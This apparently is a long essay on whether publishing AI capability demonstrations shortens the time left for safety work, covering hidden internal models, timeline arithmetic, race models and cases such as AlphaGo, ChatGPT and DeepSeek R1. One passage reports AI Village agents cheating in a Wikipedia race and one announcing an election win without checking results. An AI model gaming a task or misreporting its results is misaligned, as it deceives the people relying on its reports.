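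A reader objected that such openness would speed up other American companies a good deal, even if it taught China little. Published results would point rivals towards the right line of research and help them raise very large sums, and rivals could use the access to train their own models on the stronger model's answers. Another reader replied that investors and people in the industry basically know what is happening already, while everybody else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. The first reader found this fairly persuasive but added that the most careful companies might disclose the most and the most reckless might learn from them. A law that applied to every company would reduce that problem, whereas voluntary promises could make it worse.

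By late 2026, the gap between public and internal models was having practical effects. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that, before its general release, the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. Astra had raised productivity so much that his team brought some of its plans forward by about six months.

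Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public*, argues that hidden leads, where a company's internal models are more capable than its public ones, are bad for transparency and intensify the race unnecessarily. Using a METR chart, he calculated that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September. He wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. The calculation shows that the gap exists, but not that it makes anyone race harder. It plausibly could, because a company that can't see its rival's best model may assume it is far behind, and the rival can use that model to get a head start on the next one.

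Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, made a similar proposal a week later. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would require the company to have the model in public use for at least 90 days of that time. He thinks this would make governments and the public take notice, and he rejects the objection that some models are too dangerous to release. He argues that if a company's safeguards can't stop a customer from misusing a model, they can't be trusted while the model builds its successor.

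Sottiaux's remark is a reason against these proposals as well as for them. If an unreleased model speeds up its owner's work by months, releasing it gives everyone else the same tool. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that this is plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but guesses that the benefits are larger. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, which would help as long as users couldn't persuade them to do it anyway.

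Publishing test results reduces secrecy with fewer drawbacks than releasing the model itself. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, because employees could misuse an internal model and thieves could steal one even if it was only in storage. Barnes similarly told 80,000 Hours that the gap between what companies have internally and what anyone has properly overseen shouldn't grow arbitrarily large. Outsiders can narrow that gap without the company selling the model, though rivals would still learn from the published results what is possible.

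### Accurate measurement and spectacular promotion

Christiano's argument covers the results of evaluations, including what models do badly. The benefit he expects comes from replacing a false belief with a more accurate one, and a spectacular video may not do that. If an agent completes a difficult job once in twenty attempts and its maker posts only the success, viewers who thought the job impossible learn something true. But viewers who conclude that the agent can do it reliably overestimate the agent, and if they try it and watch it fail, they may take the next warning less seriously. Christiano's reasoning supports posting the video with the success rate, but gives little support to posting it alone.

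An honest demonstration can mislead people too. One reader who had learned a lot from the AI Village feared that viewers would see an agent lost in a pile of documents, or one that had forgotten it couldn't speak, and conclude that agents were rubbish. Most people see a single moment and don't extrapolate the trend. Repeated measurements show the trend better. METR's best-known graph, for example, tracks over time the length of tasks AI can complete.

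But accurate measurements can also work as advertising. METR had measured carefully and had no product to promote, but according to *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a famous venture capital firm still cited METR's graph as the most solid basis for investing more in AI capabilities. The essay's informal survey, which it describes as neither comprehensive nor unbiased, suggested that the most widely read writing about the graph didn't stress safety any more than other writing about frontier AI did.

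Christiano says that outsiders learn the most from published evidence, but investors and the managers who control budgets are often outsiders too. His conclusion therefore depends on such evidence affecting policy more than it affects funding. This is the weakest step in his case, and he gives reasons for it but no measurements. His other premise, that the people pushing progress fastest already know what models can do, is much more likely to be true of a widely used model than of a secret one. The public has the most to learn about a secret model, but so do competing companies.

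A demonstration's content may matter as much as its accuracy. Kokotajlo said the Village project was "doing it wrong" if its agents only did things that could have been a company's product demo. He wanted to see them make difficult ethical decisions, forecast the future and act without human help. Another reader asked the team to also show behaviour that was less charming. The team had already caught agents cheating in a race through Wikipedia pages, and had seen one announce, without checking the results, that it had won a leadership election.

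## The case that one post or one demonstration changes little

A demonstration, whether it informs people or misleads them, matters only if it changes what somebody does. Some people think a single post or video almost never does, because many other things determine how fast AI advances. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano lists skilled researchers and engineers, the time it takes to train them, better computer hardware, money from large companies and start-up investors, proven demand from customers, and good research ideas. He argues that with so many causes, most of them can't have a giant effect. When he hears the most extreme fears about training a newcomer, contributing an idea or attracting media attention, he often feels that the supposed causes together explain "way more than 100% of the variance" in the pace of progress.

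Variance measures how widely an outcome could have varied, in this case how much faster or slower AI might have progressed. Independent causes share the variance, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%, but a cause with a small share can still have a large effect. Suppose yearly investment in AI typically lands $100 billion above or below what people expected. A hundred independent causes could produce that spread if each pushed investment up or down by $10 billion, because the squares of their effects add up to the square of the total spread (100 × 10² = 100²). Each cause would then explain only 1% of the variance but still change investment by $10 billion. Christiano's remark therefore counts against treating every video as decisive, but it leaves room for a fair number of events that each matter a good deal.

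*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by Conjecture staff, lists "others would do it anyway" among the dangerous arguments for advancing capabilities. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that this is only an argument that the damage is small, not a reason to cause it, and that nobody could reasonably use it to defend pure capability work.

### Measuring what one act costs

In a comment, Shah also proposed measuring an advance by how long the rest of the field would have taken to make it. If others would have found a trick three weeks later, publishing it today shortens the time left for safety work by about three weeks, however important the trick turns out to be.

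The Conjecture staff thought that small early gains do more damage than this suggests, because pushing an exponential up a little at the start can have large effects later. Their essay has a graph of two rising curves, one starting slightly above the other. A red line marks when somebody deploys the first lethal AGI, and the higher curve reaches it much sooner.

Shah replied that the "small" increase in the graph was enormous, because it cut the time left before catastrophe by a third to a half. That equals all the progress everyone else combined would make in the time cut. He thought an advance that large might require getting GPT-3's performance from the computing power used to train GPT-2. Another reader noticed that the higher curve was about twice as high as the lower one when it reached AGI. If both curves double at the same rate, the initial gain must have been a full doubling. A jump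 that brings AGI in ten years instead of fifteen equals five years of progress.

The algebra is short. In Shah's model of proportional growth, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, ability *C* reaches a dangerous level *C*\* after a time

*T* = ln(*C*\*/*C*₀) / *k*,

where *C*₀ is the level today. An advance that multiplies ability by 1 + *g* changes this to

*T*′ = *T* − ln(1 + *g*) / *k*.

The time saved, ln(1 + *g*) / *k*, is the same whenever the gain happens. The gap in ability between the two curves keeps widening, since 5% of a large number is more than 5% of a small one. But the gap in dates stays the same, and the date determines how long safety researchers have.

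The staff answered that they had meant the graph only as a reminder that effects compound. They gave the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year. After ten years the investment is about $12 billion, but it would have had less time to grow if the discovery had come later. Shah asked why they were measuring in dollars, and why the discovery should be worth the same amount whenever it happened.

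Suppose the whole field spends $100 billion a year and that spending grows by 20% a year. An extra $2 billion is 2% of the field today, and will still be 2% in ten years if it grows at the same rate as everything else. It brings every later milestone forward by about 40 days. If the $2 billion arrives five years later, the field is about two and a half times as large and milestones come only 16 days sooner. So the staff were right that a fixed sum does more harm early on, but the reason is that the field is smaller then.

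On a steeper growth curve, the same percentage gain saves more time if it comes earlier. Suppose growth is proportional to the square of ability, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*². Ability then rises without limit at a definite future date, which is 1/(*kC*) away. A 5% gain saves about 348 days if twenty years remain, and about 35 days if two years remain. Shah's measure is still correct, because a field twenty years from that date would have needed those 348 days to make the 5% gain by itself. The measure is correct whenever the speed of progress depends only on current ability.

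A gain can bring the deadline forward by more than this if it also raises the growth rate. Suppose growth is exponential and a demonstration attracts a rival who would otherwise have stayed away, making *k* permanently 1% higher. The deadline then comes about 36 days sooner if ten years remain, or about a week sooner if two years remain. Chain-of-thought prompting may be an example. Christiano thought the delay in its spread had almost no effect on timelines, and that any effect must have come almost entirely through investment. The Conjecture staff answered that the technique had made models more impressive to outsiders and more useful to customers, which attracted attention and investment.

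A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. This counts against the idea that one advance speeds up later progress, and equally against the hope that progress later slows down and makes up for some of the lost time. But the commenter described the work as "super preliminary", with a small data set and no rigorous statistics.

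### What a single post might cost

The same measure gives a rough figure for one post, if progress is proportional to spending:

time lost = one year × (extra money the post brings in ÷ the field's yearly spending).

Suppose an investor sees a striking video and puts $10 million into an AI start-up. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. At that rate the four companies spend about $1.4 million a minute, so the video would use up about seven minutes. A thousand such videos would use up five days, and a single video would have to bring in $2 billion to use up one day.

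The total only approximates spending on AI progress, because it includes money spent on other things and leaves out researchers' salaries, start-ups and every other company. A dollar spent directly on developing AGI may also contribute ten times as much as an average dollar, in which case the video shortens the time left by a little over an hour. But Christiano thinks the most enthusiastic developers are already short of computing power and trained people, so extra money should produce less than proportional progress. And if the investor would have funded the start-up next year anyway, the field may regain some of that time later.

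The effect was much larger when the field was small. If the organisations training large language models in 2020 together spent $500 million a year (an illustrative figure), an extra $10 million would have taken about a week off the time left for safety work, roughly 1,500 times the effect in 2026. A researcher who learned in 2020 to be careful about publicity may be applying a rule that suited a much smaller field. Someone could still have a larger effect today by pointing investors towards a neglected area, where $10 million is a big share of the budget, but only to the extent that the area is holding back overall progress in AI.

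A flagship launch has a much larger effect than one post or demonstration. In a 2023 forum discussion, people guessed that ChatGPT's release had shortened timelines by between one and sixteen weeks. Even one week would equal the combined effect of about 1,400 of the $10 million videos.

If 1,000 people each work on AI safety for 40 hours a week, a video that shortens the time left by seven minutes loses nearly 30 hours of their work on average. If the video also persuades one capable person to spend an extra month on safety, it probably adds more work than it loses. This comparison leaves out the time that governments lose. It also treats all research hours as interchangeable, which they aren't when each step has to wait for the one before it.

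### Unequal effects and shared excuses

The average effect of a video can come almost entirely from rare successes, so any estimate of the expected effect has to include them. Suppose 999 videos out of 1,000 bring in no money and the last one brings in $10 billion. The average is $10 million a video, or seven minutes of the time left for safety work, but someone who looked at a dozen typical videos would conclude that videos are harmless.

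The maker of a video can sometimes tell in advance how much effect it will have. A famous researcher with a million followers and an unexpected result should expect a far larger effect than average. Somebody reposting last month's clip should expect far less, since the hundredth repost reaches people who were about to see the result anyway. The first showing may come months before anyone else would have found the result, and rivals may also learn from it that the result is possible.

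A demonstration can also affect which kind of AI people build, which a calculation based on total spending misses. The Conjecture staff argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 set the field's direction by drawing attention to how much language models improve when they get bigger. They thought that if those results had attracted less notice, researchers might have concentrated on smaller, specialised systems that would be easier to make safe. This is hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened without that attention, but it suggests that a few early demonstrations may have mattered far more than the money they brought in that year.

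The Conjecture staff also complained that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution as marginal, the contributions would quickly add up. That is true, but the benefits would add up too, and if each post does more good than harm, a thousand posts do too. It is a mistake to round a small harm down to zero while counting an equally small benefit in full. A post that reaches too few people to attract investors will usually also reach too few to influence a government.

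The excuse "somebody else would have posted it" is harder to answer. Suppose ten people with early access to a model discover the same startling ability. Each correctly expects one of the others to publish within a day, so each can say that posting first brings the news forward by at most a day. Yet if all ten had kept quiet, the ability might have stayed unknown for months. Shah's measure is right for each person who can't influence the other nine, but it badly understates what the ten could achieve by agreeing to wait. Such an agreement is hard to keep, though, because under the unilateralist's curse the most optimistic of the ten decides for everyone.

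### A warning its author withdrew

In April 2022, a reader of AI papers posted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. Google had just published results from PaLM, its large language model, and from robots guided by language models. The author thought there was a more than 30% chance that such systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The author wanted the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to organise a campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power.

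The post contained no new result, but readers still worried that it could affect timelines. One wrote that a completely convincing explanation could shorten them. Another asked for the full evidence, since the whole movement might need to change its plans. The author called that "a bit of an infohazard", information that is dangerous to spread, and declined to give irresponsible readers a research plan. But in the same reply, the author named a game-playing program and suggested thinking about how to combine it with language, which told readers roughly where to look. A third reader advised checking with the moderators before posting, because deleting a post afterwards draws more attention to it.

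One reader feared that experts would take away that AI is powerful but miss that it is dangerous. The author replied that "the sharp AI people already know". The reader disagreed, saying that many experts still had a blind spot about superhuman AI even though books and essays about it had been available for years. If the reader was right, a persuasive post could still tell some capable people something new.

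Within days the author retracted the call for a fire alarm, though not the probabilities, and described the post as "rash and ill-conceived". The reasons were mainly that the post had no clear goal and that commenters had warned a botched alarm could use up the movement's credibility or provoke hasty, badly designed laws, rather than that it might accelerate AI. For a post about results that are already public, lost credibility and bad laws may well be larger risks than lost time.

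It is hard to tell how the post affected anyone's beliefs. One reader said that predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus had hardly moved in recent weeks. Another answered that the site's median date for AGI had moved from 2043 to 2039 in the past week. Anyone who changed their forecast had probably also seen the Google papers, which had a far bigger audience than the post. Later that year, a commenter reported that AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning researchers and found a median date of 2059 for human-level AI, only two years earlier than in 2016. Since several years of striking results, including GPT-3, had barely changed the typical researcher's forecast, one forum post is unlikely to have changed it much. The few people who run or fund companies may react quite differently.

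### Whether obscurity protects a post

Later in 2022, an alignment researcher defended publishing by arguing that, by default, nobody cares. Most papers get almost no citations, and most of the citations they do get come from people who haven't read them properly. Turning a theory into something that works usually takes months and further insights, so people who build AI sensibly ignore most theories until they see evidence of success. The researcher guessed that publishing 95% of the ideas needed for an advance would shorten the time before a stranger built it by perhaps 10%, and that publishing all of them without a flashy demonstration would shorten it by perhaps 20%.

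Another safety researcher was less worried about ordinary engineers than about a few pioneers. If the fastest vehicle is a train, most people follow news about trains, but someone trying to build the first rocket may be reading obscure papers about heat-resistant tiles. Such a reader knows what to look for and doesn't need a demonstration to recognise it. The first researcher was largely persuaded, and agreed that obscurity gives much less protection against pioneers.

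Other commenters saw problems with relying on obscurity for long. A safety idea that nobody reads won't make AI safer, so an author who wants to be useful needs readers eventually. If the author succeeds, people may then go back through the old posts. One commenter feared that researchers would publish harmless-looking pieces for years and recognise the danger only when a single piece was missing and any stranger could supply it. Another pointed out that a future AI system trained on text from the web would have time to read everything.

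The argument from obscurity is much more reassuring about theories than about demonstrations, because its author said that flashy demonstrations attract the most attention, followed by the writer's reputation. An unknown person's video may still go unnoticed, but the case for ignoring the danger then depends on its small audience and on how soon someone else would have shown the same thing.

### The cost of too much caution

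If most single acts shorten the time left by only minutes, people who give up useful work to avoid them sacrifice a lot to gain very little time. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* makes this complaint about what it calls individual withdrawal. The essay distinguishes this from government regulation, which binds everyone, and from an agreed pause among companies. A person who withdraws alone can slow AI a little but can't stop it.

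The essay lists several drawbacks. AI companies that worry about safety employ alignment researchers, so there are fewer of these jobs if those companies shrink. The researchers who remain have less computing power, less access to advanced models and less influence on the people building them. Secrecy also stops them from learning from one another. The essay quotes someone from MIRI who thought the institute had been "overly cautious" about sharing ideas with other alignment researchers and had too little evidence that doing so would speed up OpenAI. Aligning a general intelligence requires knowing something about how to build one, so researchers who avoid every idea that might help capabilities may also avoid the ideas that would have worked for alignment.

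In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd writes that debates about timelines and strategy depend on detailed ideas of how AGI might work, but the people with the best ideas are the least willing to share them for fear of speeding up its development. Herd suspects that this reluctance is why the debates are so abstract and confused.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* doesn't estimate how much time withdrawal saves, and leaves readers to judge whether it is worth what is lost. In the comments on the Conjecture essay, Christiano had already tried to estimate a similar tradeoff for safety research. He supposed that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, and that as a side effect they advance capabilities a tenth as fast as they would by working on them directly. He also assumed that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a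 month does good. Multiplying these figures gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. His own estimate was nearer 1%, because capability research is only one of the things that shorten timelines.

Avoiding the risky topics could easily do more harm than that. Christiano guessed that ruling out 30% of possible safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as doing 30% less research, because people would crowd into the remaining topics. Most of the disagreement is about the second figure. Christiano thought many safety researchers would put it at 100%, or at ten times that for the best alignment work. He said the side effects are worth thinking about at 100%, and become a major reason to choose one project over another at ten times that.

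One reader of *I Would Have Solved Alignment* mocked the fear of side effects by arguing that any part in the economy might somehow help AI, so worried people should quit their jobs and live as hermits. This works against a rule that forbids every contribution, however small, but not against someone who asks how large a particular contribution is.

The main reply to the essay came from the safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The essay's writer wanted people to stop thinking about timelines and ask only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes objected that some acts shorten timelines a great deal for a tiny benefit, and that people who ignore timelines can't recognise these acts. He also argued that the essay had missed an option. If an idea is important enough that people must discover it on the way to AGI, he can keep it to himself, continue thinking about it, and discuss it freely once somebody else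 publishes it. He loses little by waiting if others would soon publish it anyway, and if they wouldn't, his silence leaves more time for safety work. Byrnes publishes some ideas and holds back others. He finds these decisions stressful and expects never to know whether he made the right ones, but he prefers this to a blanket policy.

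## Whether demonstrations bring in money and rivals

Mathematical models of technology races help show how competitors react when they learn what someone else has achieved. The evidence on how investors react comes mostly from a few famous episodes.

### What rivals do when they learn how close they are

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

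A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1. One team has a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.5, and both know both numbers. The weaker team regards defeat as no better than disaster, so it drops all precautions and scores 1.5. To win, the stronger team must then limit its safety level to 0.1, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If each team knew only its own capability, the stronger one would choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would be 20%.

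Knowing the teams' capabilities lowers the risk when the gap between them is wide. If the weaker team's capability is 0.4 and everyone knows it, the stronger team can take full precautions and still win, so the risk falls to zero. Without that knowledge, the risk would be 20%.

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. With two teams, the equilibrium safety levels, none of which can exceed 1, are:

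- *µ* / 2*e* for both teams, if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own;
- *c* / (1 + *e*) for a team that knows only its own capability;
- the winner's lead divided by *e*, if everyone knows everything.

The formula for total ignorance comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, *ε*. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which lowers the team's expected value by *ε*/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*).

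Here is the chance of disaster for three combinations of *µ* and *e*, worked out from the paper's formulas:

| *µ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Total ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues call the added risk from knowing more the curse of too much information. But in the bottom row, where skill counts for less and enmity is moderate, publishing capabilities lowers the risk compared with keeping them private. Weak teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities take large risks, and some would stop if they knew how far behind they were. So the paper doesn't support secrecy in every case, although it is best known for warning about information.

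With *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 and everyone informed, adding a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53%, a bigger increase than revealing capabilities causes in the two-team race. However, the model doesn't explain where new teams come from. It has no investors, and no team becomes more capable by watching a rival succeed. It also doesn't cover how soon a team will win, only how careful the winner will be.

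### When openness is safer

In that model the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research, where a weaker team sometimes gets lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

*P* = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

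The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52.5% of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 50.

Suppose two equally capable states are both taking full precautions, and each values a rival's safe success at 0.1. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If one of them cuts its safety level to 0.9 and *m* is 1, its expected payoff falls to 0.525 × 0.9 + 0.475 × 0.1 = 0.52, so it is better off keeping full precautions. If *m* is 50, the same cut raises its expected payoff to about 0.89.

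Learning that a rival is close is therefore dangerous mainly in a decisive race. In a less decisive race, neither side gains enough from cutting corners to make it worthwhile, and a state that learns it is far behind still has a reason to stop taking such risks. In the paper's main numerical example, revealing capabilities is riskier than hiding them only when *m* is above about 6.

This makes it important to know how decisive the race to build advanced AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues link decisiveness to how well people understand how to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing major results on nuclear fission. Once it was clearer how to build a bomb, the United States spent heavily and worked in secret. AI companies can now predict fairly well what they will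 gain from more computing power, and they use their best models to help build the next ones, so a small lead may grow. Both facts suggest that the race is more decisive than it was in 2023, which weakens the case for telling rivals exactly how far ahead or behind they are.

The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too, because each side then benefits less from its own caution. That seems true of AI, since a company in second place can still release or lose control of a dangerous system. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out that leading AI companies had regularly published their results and kept investing in safety, which the earlier model didn't predict. They also warned readers against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

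A Cold War example shows why the accuracy of a demonstration matters. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which encouraged the United States to race against a lead that didn't exist. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles quickly. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with their own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

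The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 was a real demonstration. It surprised American policymakers, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that had been repeatedly delayed. The United States launched its own satellite about four months later. That is too little time to design a satellite and a rocket from scratch, so Sputnik sped up an existing programme.

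### What a before-and-after comparison can prove

Most evidence about AI demonstrations resembles the Sputnik story, in that somebody shows something impressive and then money or a rival product follows. This order of events rules out the money or rival product having caused the demonstration, but it does little to show what would have happened without the demonstration.

A government announcement that follows a famous AI result can easily be a coincidence. Suppose 30 governments each announce a large AI programme about once every five years, at random. The chance that at least one of them does so in any given two months is about 64%. Someone who looks for a government response in the two months after a famous result will therefore usually find an announcement, even if governments ignore demonstrations.

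The choice of cases also exaggerates the effect. People remember AlphaGo and ChatGPT partly because so much followed, and forget the many impressive results that drew no response. A fair test would start with a list of demonstrations chosen before anyone knew the outcome. Comparing companies or countries that saw a result with similar ones that didn't would also help, but this is difficult because news about AI reaches almost everyone at once.

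Timing and signs of earlier preparation can help show whether a demonstration led to new spending or competition. If a company launches a rival product within weeks, it must have done most of the work beforehand. A new budget that decision-makers explicitly link to the demonstration is better evidence that it had an effect, though politicians sometimes cite a famous event to support a plan they already had.

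### AlphaGo and two governments

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind had published its method in *Nature* that January, so researchers didn't need the match to learn how the program worked. The match reached a much larger audience, in a country where Go is a national pastime.

Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced it would invest one trillion won, then about $860 million, in AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. According to press reports, officials had already been planning a national AI institute, and the match hastened the announcement. South Korea had also been funding a large project on language software since 2013.

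The president's explanation and the two-day gap make it unlikely that the timing was a coincidence, or that officials designed the whole programme after the match. AlphaGo probably brought the announcement forward and may have enlarged the budget, but nobody can tell by how much. Any effect on the time left for safety work is even harder to find, because South Korean laboratories did not go on to lead the field.

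China's response was larger and took longer. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and in July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", but the match against Ke Jie came too late to have started the national plan. The government had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016 and added AI to a list of major national science projects by early 2017. Chinese officials had also seen the Obama administration's reports on AI in late 2016.

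The match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate, since it came before all of these steps. But Chinese technology companies were already investing heavily in AI by then. The search company Baidu, for example, had opened a deep-learning institute in 2013. AlphaGo may have helped Chinese officials win an argument inside the government, much as publicity about GPT-3 may have helped Google's researchers win one inside their company. That would matter, but less than creating a rival from nothing.

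### ChatGPT, Google and the investors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". Many of OpenAI's customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5. Adding a free public chat page was enough to attract a huge audience within weeks.

About three weeks later, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. It could move quickly because it had already built LaMDA, a conversational model it had described in 2021 but had not generally released. Anthropic also launched its first Claude in March 2023, having held it back before ChatGPT appeared.

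These launches show that ChatGPT changed what companies were willing to release. The evidence that it also changed their research is weaker but more worrying. Google merged its two main AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and the combined group introduced a new family of models, Gemini, that December. The merger put more people and computing power behind a single effort, and competition from OpenAI probably had something to do with it. *The New York Times* also reported that Google had planned a "green lane" to get products through its ethics reviews faster. That resembles what the race models predict when rivals discover that they are close, though a faster review may be just as good.

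According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) reached about $25 billion in 2023, eight or nine times as much as in 2022. But private investment in AI as a whole fell over the same period, from about $103 billion to about $96 billion, so generative AI's share rose from roughly 3% to 26%.

Some of that money had probably moved from other kinds of AI, and some start-ups had probably begun to describe themselves differently. Moving money can still shorten timelines if large language models are closer to dangerous systems than the projects that lost funding, which seems likely. Investment might also have fallen much further without ChatGPT, because high interest rates were hurting start-ups of every kind.

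The largest single deal was partly under way before ChatGPT launched. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and newspapers reported in October 2022, a month before the launch, that the two companies were discussing further funding. ChatGPT's success may still have raised the price or settled doubts at Microsoft.

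ChatGPT is the best evidence that showing people what AI can do attracts money and competition. Companies changed their plans within weeks of its release, the press reported their reasons at the time, and the shift in investment was too large to be ordinary variation. But ChatGPT was a free product that millions of people could use every day. A video of the same model would have given investors much less reason to think that customers would pay.

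### OpenAI's own forecast

OpenAI tried to predict this kind of effect before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, has a short section on "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and shorten timelines. OpenAI gave this danger as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

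Forecasters with strong records in competitions expected that a quieter launch and a further six-month delay would help. OpenAI asked them about specific signs of acceleration, but it didn't publish their numbers or say which signs they considered.

The direction of the forecast is useful, since these forecasters had no obvious reason to favour caution. But a decision depends on the size of the effect. OpenAI gave up a great deal of time by launching in March if a delay would have slowed rivals by five months, but it may have been right to go ahead if the delay would have slowed them by a week. Readers can't tell which figure is closer to the forecasters' view or check whether their predictions came true, and OpenAI called the method experimental.

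A separate analysis found that GPT-4 was most likely to affect international stability by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. The Chinese company Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, two days after GPT-4 came out, which was too soon for GPT-4 to have sped up its release. Baidu had announced the product in February and had been building Ernie language models since 2019, though it may well have hurried because of ChatGPT.

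### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek described its training method and let anyone download the model. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most popular free download in Apple's American app store, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

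Investors sold Nvidia's shares because they thought R1 showed that good models needed fewer chips, so this demonstration initially drove investment away from part of the industry. But within two weeks Google's parent company and Amazon had announced very large spending plans for the year. R1 doesn't explain those plans, because Microsoft had announced a similar one at the start of January, before R1 came out.

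Sam Altman called R1 impressive and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The company launched a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had announced the model in December and promised it for about the end of January. R1 already showed users its reasoning, and in early February OpenAI began showing them more of o3-mini's. In August it released language models that anyone could download, its first since GPT-2.

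R1's effect therefore seems clearer on what OpenAI disclosed than on what it invented. A company can bring forward a launch only if it already has something to launch. An earlier launch may still leave less time for safety testing, and it lets other companies see the product sooner, but it doesn't mean the company will reach the next dangerous ability sooner.

An earlier demonstration may have helped DeepSeek. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it showed that results improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and with more time to think. OpenAI kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning, but DeepSeek previewed a similar model about ten weeks later. This fits the theory of existence proofs well, though DeepSeek had already published its own reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in February 2024. Its researchers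 already had much of the skill, and OpenAI's announcement may have given them confidence and a target.

### Two proofs within a day

A later pair of announcements shows the difference between research and disclosure clearly. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a basic logic problem in which a computer must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Roughly, it held that in the worst case the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of values to choose.

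Anthropic posted its own refutation at 05:12 Universal Time on 27 October, still the evening of the 26th in California. According to a note on the proof's origins in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. By this account, OpenAI's success did not inspire Anthropic's, although the announcement dates alone might suggest that it did.

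OpenAI's announcement therefore can't have caused the discovery, but it may have led Anthropic to publish sooner. The note mentions OpenAI's result, so somebody at Anthropic finished the note after hearing about the rival proof. Anthropic doesn't say whether the news changed its schedule. If it did, OpenAI's publicity sped up disclosure without speeding up the research.

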